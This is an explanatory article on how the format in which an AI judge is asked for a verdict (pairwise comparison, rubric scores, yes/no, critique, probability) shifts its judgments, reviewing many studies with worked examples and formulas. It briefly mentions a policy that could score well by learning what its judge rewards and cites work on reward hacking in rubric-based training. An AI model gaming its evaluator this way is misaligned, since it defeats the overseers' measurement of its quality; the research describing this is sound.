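# How elicitation format changes the judgments of AI overseers

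## Five ways to ask an AI overseer for a judgment

An AI overseer, or judge, is a language model that evaluates the output of another language model, called the policy. Developers use judges to measure how good a policy is and to improve it. Both uses require a verdict, which is the part of the judge's output that can be counted, such as a letter, a score, a yes or no, or a probability. A judge can compare two answers, score one answer against a written standard, say whether an answer is correct, describe its faults in prose, or estimate how likely it is to be right. The elicitation format is the form of both the request and the judgment. Researchers disagree about how much the format changes the judgment itself.

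### Why models grade other models

A program can grade code by running tests, or a multiple-choice answer by checking it against a key, but much of what people ask of a chatbot has no key because many different essays or explanations would be acceptable. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong language model to judge such cases, which they called "LLM-as-a-judge", a name still in use. They wanted to match human preferences, but these are slow and expensive to collect, and older automatic measures mostly count how many words an answer shares with a reference text. They argued that a model trained on human feedback already tends to favour what people like, and that it can also explain its choices.

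*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it takes 200 person-hours for people, rather than an AI overseer, to label the feedback that five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs. New models come out every few weeks, and the feedback from each one would need labeling too.

On a benchmark, the verdicts add up to a score. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 test items and 48,562 separate criteria, and a person or a model has to decide whether each answer meets the criteria that apply to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses HealthBench as one of its cases. Verdicts also produce training data. A record of which of two answers is better is preference data, from which a policy can learn what people (or judges) prefer. A developer can also have a judge score a large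 set of example answers and then train on only the top fraction, a use studied in *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the verdict becomes the reward. Judges are also used after training. The policy may write several answers, of which the user gets the one the judge rates highest ("best-of-N" selection), or it may receive the judge's comments and try again. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers reward, selection and revision.

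These uses need different things from a verdict. A benchmark needs scores that mean the same thing for every model. A data filter, as Gondara and colleagues point out, needs only a ranking, and it breaks ties between candidates at random. Best-of-N selection needs only the top of the ranking to be right.

### One question, two answers, five requests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "When is Earth closest to the Sun?" and two answers come back.

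The short answer: "In early January."

The long answer reads, "Earth is closest to the Sun in early July, at a point in its orbit called perihelion. The orbit is an ellipse, not a perfect circle, so the distance changes by about five million kilometres over the year. The seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis, not from this change in distance."

The short answer is correct. The long answer has one wrong word, "July", which is when Earth is farthest from the Sun. Everything else in it is true, and a reader who doesn't notice the error would find it more informative than the short one. A judge might be asked about them in the following ways. Each request comes after the text of the question and the answer or answers.

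| Format | Request | What comes back from a judge that catches the error |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | "Which answer is better? Reply A, B or TIE." | One choice for the pair: A, if the short answer is A |
| Separate scoring against a rubric | "Score this answer from 1 to 5. 5: correct and clear. 3: correct on the main point, with a minor mistake elsewhere. 1: wrong on the main point. Reply with the number." | One number per answer: 5 for the short, 1 for the long |
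| Yes/no verification | "Is this answer correct? Reply YES or NO." | One word per answer: YES for the short, NO for the long |
| Open critique | "Assess this answer. Describe what is right or wrong with it." | Prose. For the long answer: "The date is wrong; Earth is closest in early January. The rest is accurate." |
| Probability elicitation | "What is the probability that this answer is correct? Reply with a percentage." | One percentage per answer: perhaps 97% for the short, 4% for the long |

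A comparison only ranks the answers. If both had said July, one could still have won. Some versions also record how much better one answer is. Gondara and colleagues, for example, let the judge choose among five verdicts, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

Separate scoring gives each answer its own score, on a scale the researcher chooses. Zheng and colleagues used 1 to 10, and the judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, sorts the rubrics used with these scales by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, as in the table. An analytic rubric yields separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into propositions, such as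 "gives the date as early January", and the judge decides only whether each one is true of the answer.

Yes/no verification asks the overseer a single yes/no question about the whole answer. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, show a model a programming task and a program and ask, "Does the code meet the requirement?" A NO doesn't show how wrong the answer is, so a long answer with one false word gets the same verdict as an answer with nothing true in it.

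An open critique, by contrast, keeps the detail but produces nothing that can be counted. Either a person or another program turns it into a verdict, or it is used directly. In Zhang and colleagues' revision experiments, for instance, the judge writes feedback and the policy uses it to rewrite its answer.

There are two ways to get a probability from an overseer. The first is to ask for a number, as in the table. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) uses nearly the same words for everyday statements ("What is the probability that the statement is true?"), and has a second version that asks for five estimates with weights that sum to 1. The second way is to read the probability from the model itself. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software can record the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead of keeping only the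 likeliest. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish the mode of these probabilities from their mean. Suppose a judge scoring the short answer puts probability 0.5 on the score 5, 0.3 on 4 and 0.2 on 1. The mode is 5, but the mean is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.9, which reflects the judge's doubt. Software can also read the probabilities of the letters A and B or of YES and NO, so this method can be used with three of the other formats.

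### Real prompts mix the formats

Most prompts in use combine the formats in the table. Rubric grading often consists of repeated yes/no verification, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program adds up the results. Pombal and colleagues describe rubric-based evaluation in general this way. Critiques are also common. In Zheng and colleagues' standard prompts for both comparisons and scores, the judge has to write a short explanation before giving the letter or number. In one prompt from Zhang and colleagues, the judge gives an explanation and then answers true or false. Another reverses the order, and a third keeps the explanation field but requires the judge to leave it empty. In the comparison prompt from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the judge answers A, B or TIE and gives a confidence rating.

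Jin and Chen layer their prompts in this way. They give the model the same program and requirement three times, asking once for only a yes or no, once for a yes or no with an explanation, and once for a repair of the code as well. The longest prompt asks for the explanation and repair only if the model answers NO.

With a mixed prompt, it can be unclear which part of the response counts as the judgment. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), a replication of Jin and Chen, scores the answers with two parsers (programs that extract the verdict). The original parser takes the first YES or NO anywhere in the response, while the stricter one accepts only a verdict on its own line or after the word "Answer". Only the original parser finds a verdict in a reply that opens with "NO." and continues on the same line.

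### What has to stay fixed

A verdict depends on at least four things: the answer, the criteria, the judge model and the format. To attribute a change in verdict to the format, a researcher has to hold the other three constant, and the criteria are the easiest to change by accident. If a researcher adds "explains why the distance varies" to the rubric, the long answer earns credit that the short one cannot. It would earn the same credit in a comparison whose instructions mentioned explanation, so the difference comes from the criteria rather than the format.

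Gondara and colleagues deal with this by starting all their separate-scoring prompts with the same preamble, which names helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and changing only the final instruction. Pombal and colleagues instead have their judges rule on each criterion in turn, rule on all of them at once, or directly estimate the fraction the answer satisfies.

The separation is never perfect, because a comparison necessarily shows the judge a second answer and asking for a repair adds a task. The judge also answers a slightly different question in each format. If the long answer had said January, both answers would pass verification, and the long one might fairly win the comparison without any contradiction. But a judge whose only criterion is correctness contradicts itself if it answers YES for the short answer and NO for the long one, then picks the long one when it sees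 them together.

### Three effects and two kinds of error

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "What is the error in this answer?" presupposes that there is an error, and a judge that accepts this will find some fault with the answer "In early January", perhaps that it omits the exact day.

A position effect is a change in the verdict caused only by where an answer, option or criterion appears in the prompt. For example, a judge comparing a short answer with a long one picks whichever is in position A.

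A verbosity effect is a change in an overseer's judgment caused by added length that does not improve the answer, such as when "In early January, that is, near the start of the month of January" outscores "In early January". Preferring the long answer in the example does not by itself prove a verbosity effect, because its extra sentences give the reader information. A clean test needs an answer lengthened with padding that adds no information.

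The false acceptance rate is the share of bad answers that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good answers that it fails. Farrag uses these terms for code, where a YES on a buggy program is a false acceptance and a NO on a correct one is a false rejection. Other papers often report the complements. Jain and colleagues, for example, give a true positive rate, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and a true negative rate, the share of bad answers that it fails. So a true negative rate of 70% means a false acceptance rate of 30%.

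It takes both rates to describe a judge, and the formula that Jain and colleagues use makes it plain why. If a fraction *g* of the answers is good, then

share passed = *g* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *g*) × false acceptance rate.

Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are good, and a judge wrongly fails 5% of the good answers and wrongly passes half of the bad ones. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5% of the answers. This pass rate is only 0.5 percentage points above the true share of good answers, even though the judge misses half of the bad ones.

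Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. This differs from a false acceptance rate, because a judge that makes only two mistakes in a thousand judgments, both of them acceptances, is 100% lenient. Comparisons have no pass mark, so neither rate applies to them directly. The closest equivalent is a count like that of Pombal and colleagues, who record how often an answer that should lose a comparison wins or ties.

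### Is the format a hidden variable?

The thesis is that the elicitation format can change the verdict on an unchanged answer, and that the people who rely on the verdict often haven't examined the format. Gondara and colleagues write that the scoring format is "rarely justified or ablated" (an ablation changes one component and keeps the rest fixed). Vaugrante and Hagendorff make the wider complaint that the field has no standards for designing judges. Researchers choose the prompt, scale and model by intuition, so two studies can reach different conclusions about the same facts. For example, one team might ask for comparisons and report that the wordier policy is ahead, while another asks for yes or no and reports that it is behind. If neither paper discusses the format in any depth, a reader will probably attribute the difference to the policies.

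The opposing view is that a good judge gives the same verdict however anyone asks. A judge that knows Earth is closest to the Sun in January should return A, 5 and 1, YES and NO, and a high and a low percentage, as in the table. On this view, a judge whose verdicts change with the wording understood the question poorly, and the remedy is a better judge. Some evidence supports this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff themselves name the choice of model as the main source of variation, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes stronger judges as less biased, though not unbiased.

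If format problems are only a symptom of weak judges, they should fade as judges improve, and improving the model will help more than changing the prompt. If format matters in its own right, even a strong judge's verdicts will change more when the format changes than when the same request is repeated. The comparison with repeated requests is needed because a language model can answer the same request differently each time; Zhang and colleagues gave each request to the judge five times to see how often the verdict held. Both views could also be partly right. A format might shift the threshold for passing without changing how the answers rank, which would matter a good deal for a benchmark that reports pass rates but hardly at all for best-of-N selection.

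## The case for comparing two answers

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927, and educators later applied the idea to student work. Judges repeatedly say which of two pieces is better, and a formula turns their choices into a common scale. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces this history. People who favor having AI overseers compare answers start from the same hunch, that ranking two things is easier than measuring either one.

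### A referee instead of a ruler

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues that a typical judge is better at telling which of two answers is better than at measuring how good each one is. A gap between scores of 0.81 and 0.86 is hard to interpret, the scale can shift between prompts, and scores can bunch up near the top. Sood reanalysed 480 answers scored by a cheap judge, GPT-4.1-nano, and by GPT-5 as a reference. The cheap judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the answers, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it scored two answers differently, its choice of the better one matched GPT-5's 73.6% of the time.

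Sood got these comparisons by subtracting separate scores, so they show only that the order of the scores is more trustworthy than their size. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, tests the formats directly. Judges that scored two answers side by side picked the preferred one more accurately, by up to 18%, than judges that scored one at a time. Giving worked examples to the judges that scored one at a time closed little of the gap.

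Comparing two answers directly also reveals differences that a coarse score misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* includes 3,662 pairs of answers that received the same score when judged separately, although the reference preferred one of them. When the judge compared the answers directly, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

When Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena in 2023, they checked judges against people's choices between two answers. Much human preference data still has this form, so a researcher can use it to test a judge that compares answers without converting the data first. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes comparisons as generally more stable than separate scores and closer to human judgment.

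Comparison doesn't always do better than separate scoring. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that separate scoring tended to work better and cost less for qualities such as the negativity of political advertisements. Each score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which is much finer than a single whole number. Comparison may therefore have done better in other studies partly because the scores were crude. Consistent with this, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that using weighted averages on a 100-point scale reduced the share of pairs where one judge's scores conflicted with its comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9%.

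### Estimating a win rate

Someone choosing between two policies, A and B, often wants to know how frequently A's answer would beat B's on a random question, counting a tie as half a win. Comparisons measure this directly. But a simple count of verdicts includes all the judge's mistakes, and Sood proposes a correction.

A trusted judge, or a person, first labels a small set of pairs. The cheap judge gives every pair a margin *z*, which is positive when it favours A. The researcher uses the labelled pairs to fit a curve for how often A really wins at each margin, such as

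chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*z*)),

and then averages these chances over all the unlabelled pairs. In Sood's data β was 4.26. If the margins on three questions are 0.1, 0 and −0.2, the chances are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30, and A's estimated win rate is 47%. Counting one win, one tie and one loss would have given 50%. The correction works only if the cheap judge errs in the same way on the labelled questions as on the rest.

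### From win rates to quality scores

Twenty policies have 190 win rates between them. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, condenses these into one quality score per policy, written θ. It assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the stronger policy 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Run backwards, the formula turns a win rate *p* into a gap between scores:

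θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a judge compares three policies, 100 times per pair. A beats B 60 times, a score gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41. B beats C 70 times, a score gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85. If C's score is set at 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is about 1.25, so A should beat C about 78 times.

Suppose A beats C only 72 times. No three scores reproduce all three results, so a program finds the scores that make the whole record most probable. It multiplies each count of wins by the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that win, adds the products, and adjusts the scores to maximize the total. The resulting scores are A = 1.06, B = 0.74 and C = 0.

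| Pair | Wins in 100 comparisons | Wins the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 58 |
| B over C | 70 | 68 |
| A over C | 72 | 74 |

Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, which multiplies these scores by about 174 and would put A 184 points above C.

### Verdicts that go in circles

The model gives each policy a single score, so it cannot represent intransitive verdicts, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such verdicts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, 4.0% of instructions produced intransitive verdicts when the three models being compared were far apart in quality, and 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23% in every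 case.

Averaging over the benchmark left no outright cycles among the 20 models, but the rankings still changed with the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

Newer judges have the problem too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. They then counted how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Verdicts from Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of them, needed 1.1 changes on average when six different models had written the answers and 4.1 when one model had written all six.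 Graduate students' verdicts needed 2.2 and 6.5 changes, though different students judged the two orders, which adds some disagreement.

Feng and colleagues think judges change their criteria from pair to pair. Having the judge write one rubric per question and keep to it reduced the count by 11%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives a related explanation, that a cycle can result from mixing several coherent rankings. A judge that sometimes puts accuracy first and sometimes brevity could produce a cycle this way. Many violations are milder than a cycle. In the TrustJudge study, Wang and colleagues trace most of them to ties, where the judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers A to C. This can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

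According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), this inconsistency has little effect on a ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the fit by exactly the gap between the two scores. In the example above, a win for B over A instead of the reverse lowers the fit by 0.32, while a win for C over A lowers it by 1.06. Inconsistent verdicts are concentrated in close pairs, where they change the fit least. When Brocai and Becker had small models rank 200 school texts by readability, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on 22% of pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

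This is a good defence of comparison for ranking texts that differ widely. It is weaker for a leaderboard of near-equal systems, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, and for best-of-N selection, where one policy writes all the candidates and pairs are usually close.

A researcher can at least measure the circularity easily. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of circular triples divided by the largest number possible. If one answer beats three others and those three beat each other in a circle, there is one circular triple out of a possible two, so the coefficient is 0.5. A high value doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same ranking. On decisions about emergency patients and homeless households, a Llama model had the fewest circular triples, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings.

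### The number of comparisons

Scoring 100 answers separately takes 100 requests. Comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 requests, or 9,900 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Researchers can skip most pairs and use the Bradley-Terry model to estimate the rest. They can also choose opponents as they go. Xu and colleagues place a new model on a leaderboard by matching it against models near its estimated level. On a leaderboard of 20, this takes 5 opponents instead of 19. Their rankings were nearly as good as those from a full tournament.

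### The winner may still be bad

Bradley-Terry scores can't show whether the winner of a comparison is any good, because adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Sood accepts that win rates aren't enough for safety thresholds or absolute guarantees.

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested five review procedures on 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini read only titles and abstracts. In one procedure, it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In the other, it compared papers in pairs, about ten comparisons per paper, and a program converted the results into Elo ratings. The two procedures ranked the papers about equally well, as their correlations with human reviewers' scores were 0.42 and 0.41.

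When papers needed a score of 6 to be accepted, separate scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had put below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%. But Huang and Zhou had rescaled the Elo ratings so that the lowest paper got 1 and the highest got 10, which puts some papers below 6 however good the batch is. They then ran the test on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each procedure's cut-off so that it rejected the true share, 59.5%. Separate scoring now agreed with the reviewers slightly better (0.112 against 0.079, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though neither procedure was more accurate than rejecting every paper. Separate scoring also used 3 requests per paper, while comparison used 12.5.

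Of the other three procedures, a tournament that paired papers with similar records did badly, with a correlation of 0.08. Showing the judge three similar papers with their known scores gave 0.37, and having it score five papers together gave 0.39. On the 126 papers with usable citation data, scoring in groups of five had the highest correlation with citations of the five procedures, at 0.38, compared with 0.31 for Elo and 0.24 for separate scoring. Human reviewers reached 0.57. Scoring in groups was also the only procedure whose scores still clearly predicted citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the reviewers' scores. The sample is small and comes from one conference, but the result fits with *MENLO*, where judges also gave scores while seeing a competing answer. It suggests that some of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing other answers and doesn't require picking a winner.

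### The "Coin Flip Judge" study

Few studies repeat the same comparison often enough to show how consistent a judge's verdicts are. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 29 questions in ten categories. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Each judge compared the two answers 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10, for a total of 8,700 requests.

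Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of trials that disagree with the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in every trial on 8 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, but each had a flip rate above 20% on 8 others. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question. Removing the deliberate randomness from the judges' output lowered the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%. The two judges favoured the same outcome on 22 of the 29 questions, and rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. GPT-4o-mini also favoured answer A, but it had written every answer A, so this may not be purely an effect of order.

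A single comparison matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and 50 trials were not enough to reach 95%.

When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap between the two was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that comparing answers makes judges pick a winner even when the answers don't really differ in quality.

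### Finer perception or a forced decision?

The study's numbers don't quite support that conclusion. Its significance test checks whether one model's answers scored higher across all the questions, and it could show no overall difference even if every pair had a clear winner. Repeated scores of the same answer varied by about 0.6 points. With 50 scores per answer, that much noise would produce an average gap of roughly 0.1 between equally good answers, and both observed gaps are larger. The judges could also declare a tie, so they weren't strictly forced to choose. A judge that picks the same answer 50 times out of 50, with the two answers shown in random order, is responding to something in the answers.

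The study has no reference verdicts to show whether that something is quality. The 78.5% accuracy on pairs with equal scores is good evidence that judges perceive finer differences when they compare answers, but that sample included only pairs in which one answer was better. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs in which neither answer was better. They wrote pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, and told four judges to assess the formatting alone. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the answers, they chose a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt offered that option and it was the right verdict.

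An AI judge comparing two answers often detects real differences that it misses when scoring each answer separately, but it also picks a winner when the answers don't differ in any relevant way. It gives the same letter either way, so the verdict doesn't distinguish the two cases. Repeating the comparison will reveal a judge that is guessing, but not one that consistently favors confident phrasing.

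## The case for scoring each answer against a rubric

A choice of A or B doesn't show why the judge preferred the winner. People who favour rubrics want someone to write down in advance what a good answer needs, and the judge to report on each item. This replaces one vague question ("How good is this?") with several that the judge can check against the text. If a score looks wrong, a person can find the criterion responsible and dispute it, which is hard to do with a single 7 out of 10. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that rubrics also let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no answer key, and that even where a key exists, a rubric can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct final answer.

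### Two examples from medicine

HealthBench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and their criteria fall under five headings, including accuracy and completeness. Pombal and colleagues reproduce the grading prompt. The judge reads a conversation and one criterion, writes an explanation, and returns true or false. If a criterion has several parts, the answer has to meet all of them. When a criterion describes a fault, such as "Is overly verbose", "true" means the answer has that fault. The judge does not see how many points a criterion carries.

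The itemised results are useful for auditing because they can show weaknesses that an average does not. The survey reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year but remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format for training. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then judged the policy's answers using the rubric. The resulting policies scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than policies whose judge simply gave a score from 1 to 10.

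In an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a judge gave a more useful reward when it had explicit criteria, even ones that the same model had written. They trained policies on some of HealthBench's questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with plain 1-to-10 scoring earned 23.9%, and the one trained with rubric scoring earned 35.9%. Part of this difference comes from the reference answers, since a judge that saw the reference but no rubric produced a policy that earned 31.7%. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without references, the policy earned 32.7%.

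GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so a policy could have scored well just by learning what this judge rewards. But the policies trained with rubrics also improved by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science exam, where results don't depend on a judge's preferences. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", applied to every question.

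### Described levels or a checklist

"Scoring against a rubric" can mean asking a judge which described level on a scale best fits an answer, or asking only whether the answer meets each criterion on a checklist and having a program compute the score. HealthBench uses a checklist. *Rubrics as Rewards* tests both a computed score and a hybrid in which the judge reads the checklist and gives one overall rating. Policies trained with the hybrid performed best.

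In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges on both kinds of criteria, using material that people had already graded. On two checklist datasets, three inexpensive language models matched the human verdict 70% to 80% of the time. On a set of learners' essays with described levels, they chose the human level only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a scale offers more wrong answers than a checklist. A more informative result is that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven datasets with levels, and were stricter than people on most of them. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that human raters may follow conventions missing from the level descriptions. The raters had also worked from each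 dataset's original instructions, while the judges read a rewritten rubric, which may account for some of the gap.

A checklist leaves less room for such conventions, but its accuracy can depend on whether its items come from the answer or the reference. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), judges labeled how well a reference supported an answer. When the label depended on completeness, splitting the answer into claims and checking each one was less accurate than a single overall judgment, probably because a missing point isn't among the claims. Splitting the reference into parts and checking whether the answer covered each one beat the overall judgment by 12.5 to 21.3 points on one dataset, and used 28% to 29% more text. A checklist of required content resembles this second procedure.

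### Computing the score

Let *wᵢ* be the weight of criterion *i*, negative if the criterion describes a fault, and let *sᵢ* be 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. The usual weighted score is

score = (sum of *wᵢsᵢ* over all criteria) / (sum of the positive *wᵢ*).

A program normally raises negative results to 0. HealthBench does this only after averaging over all the conversations.

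A rubric for the question of when Earth is closest to the Sun could have three criteria: "gives the date as early January" (5 points), "says that the orbit is an ellipse" (3 points) and "says that the changing distance causes the seasons" (−4 points). The best possible total is 8.

| Answer | Early January (5) | Ellipse (3) | Distance causes seasons (−4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The short answer, "In early January." | met | not met | not met | 5/8 = 0.63 |
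| The long answer, which says July | not met | met | not met | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| A third answer, with the right date, the ellipse and the false claim about seasons | met | met | met | (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.50 |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that gives credit for each fault an answer avoids. In the example, this adds 4 points to every total and raises the maximum to 12, so the scores become 0.75, 0.58 and 0.67 and their order stays the same. But a blank answer now earns 4/12 = 0.33 instead of 0, which matters if anyone compares averages from two benchmarks that use different formulas.

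The weights can decide which answer wins. If the ellipse were worth 5 points and the date 3, the answer that says July would beat the correct short one. Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Removing these labels did not lower the score on HealthBench, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them.

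### Simple rubrics and refined ones

Physicians are expensive, so most rubrics for training come from language models. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that carelessly generated rubrics can be worse than no rubric. They tested judges on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and on about 10,000 human preferences from PPE. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the right answer.

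| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Simple, from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Simple, after reading sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights from a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
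| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

A rubric that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone lowered its accuracy on JudgeBench by almost 13 points, to below chance. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic criteria that add noise. Ties may also contribute, since two answers often both meet a generic criterion, and Shen and colleagues count the judge as preferring an answer only if its score is strictly higher.

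Their refinement starts with eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model reads them and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate good answers from each other, and the model splits it into narrower ones. One filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and another removes near-duplicates. The loop ends after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, this raised the average number of criteria from 7.4 to about 20.

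The reason for the last step, the weighting, is a bound on the chance of a wrong verdict. Treat each criterion as a vote that leans towards the better answer by an average amount μ, with some noise around it. If **w** is the list of weights, **μ** the list of leanings and **Σ** the table of how the noise in different votes varies together, then

chance of error ≤ exp(−½ × (**w**ᵀ**μ**)² / (**w**ᵀ**Σw**)).

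With *m* equally good and independent criteria whose noise has variance σ², the fraction equals *m*μ²/σ², so more criteria make the bound tighter. If the criteria are copies of one another, the fraction stays at μ²/σ² however many there are. Shen and colleagues therefore use unlabelled answers to estimate how much the criteria overlap, and give less weight to those that repeat each other.

Much of the improvement seems to depend on the sample answers. When GPT-4o read only its own samples, the best refined version reached 62.3% instead of 73.3%. Gemini's answers to hard questions may have helped by containing the solutions. Shen and colleagues also used refined rubrics to train two small policies. On two other benchmarks, one of them the hard part of HealthBench, these policies did better than policies trained with simpler rubrics.

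*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how far model-written rubrics fall short of human ones. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer often looks better because it is longer, tidier or more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers. Seven judges picked the better answer 39% to 57% of the time with no rubric, 47% to 60% with rubrics they wrote themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human rubrics. Sampling more model-written rubrics didn't help.

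One user in RubricBench asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards an answer that asks for the rate, while the model's rubric checks the arithmetic and so favors an answer that assumes 3%. Another user wants code that converts every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human rubric requires the answer to say so, but the model's rubric calls for particular programming tools. In both cases the model wrote criteria that took the request at face value, then marked down the honest answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that models miss the detailed clinical criteria in HealthBench's rubrics. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) argues that models can generate the needed criteria but are poor at selecting them.

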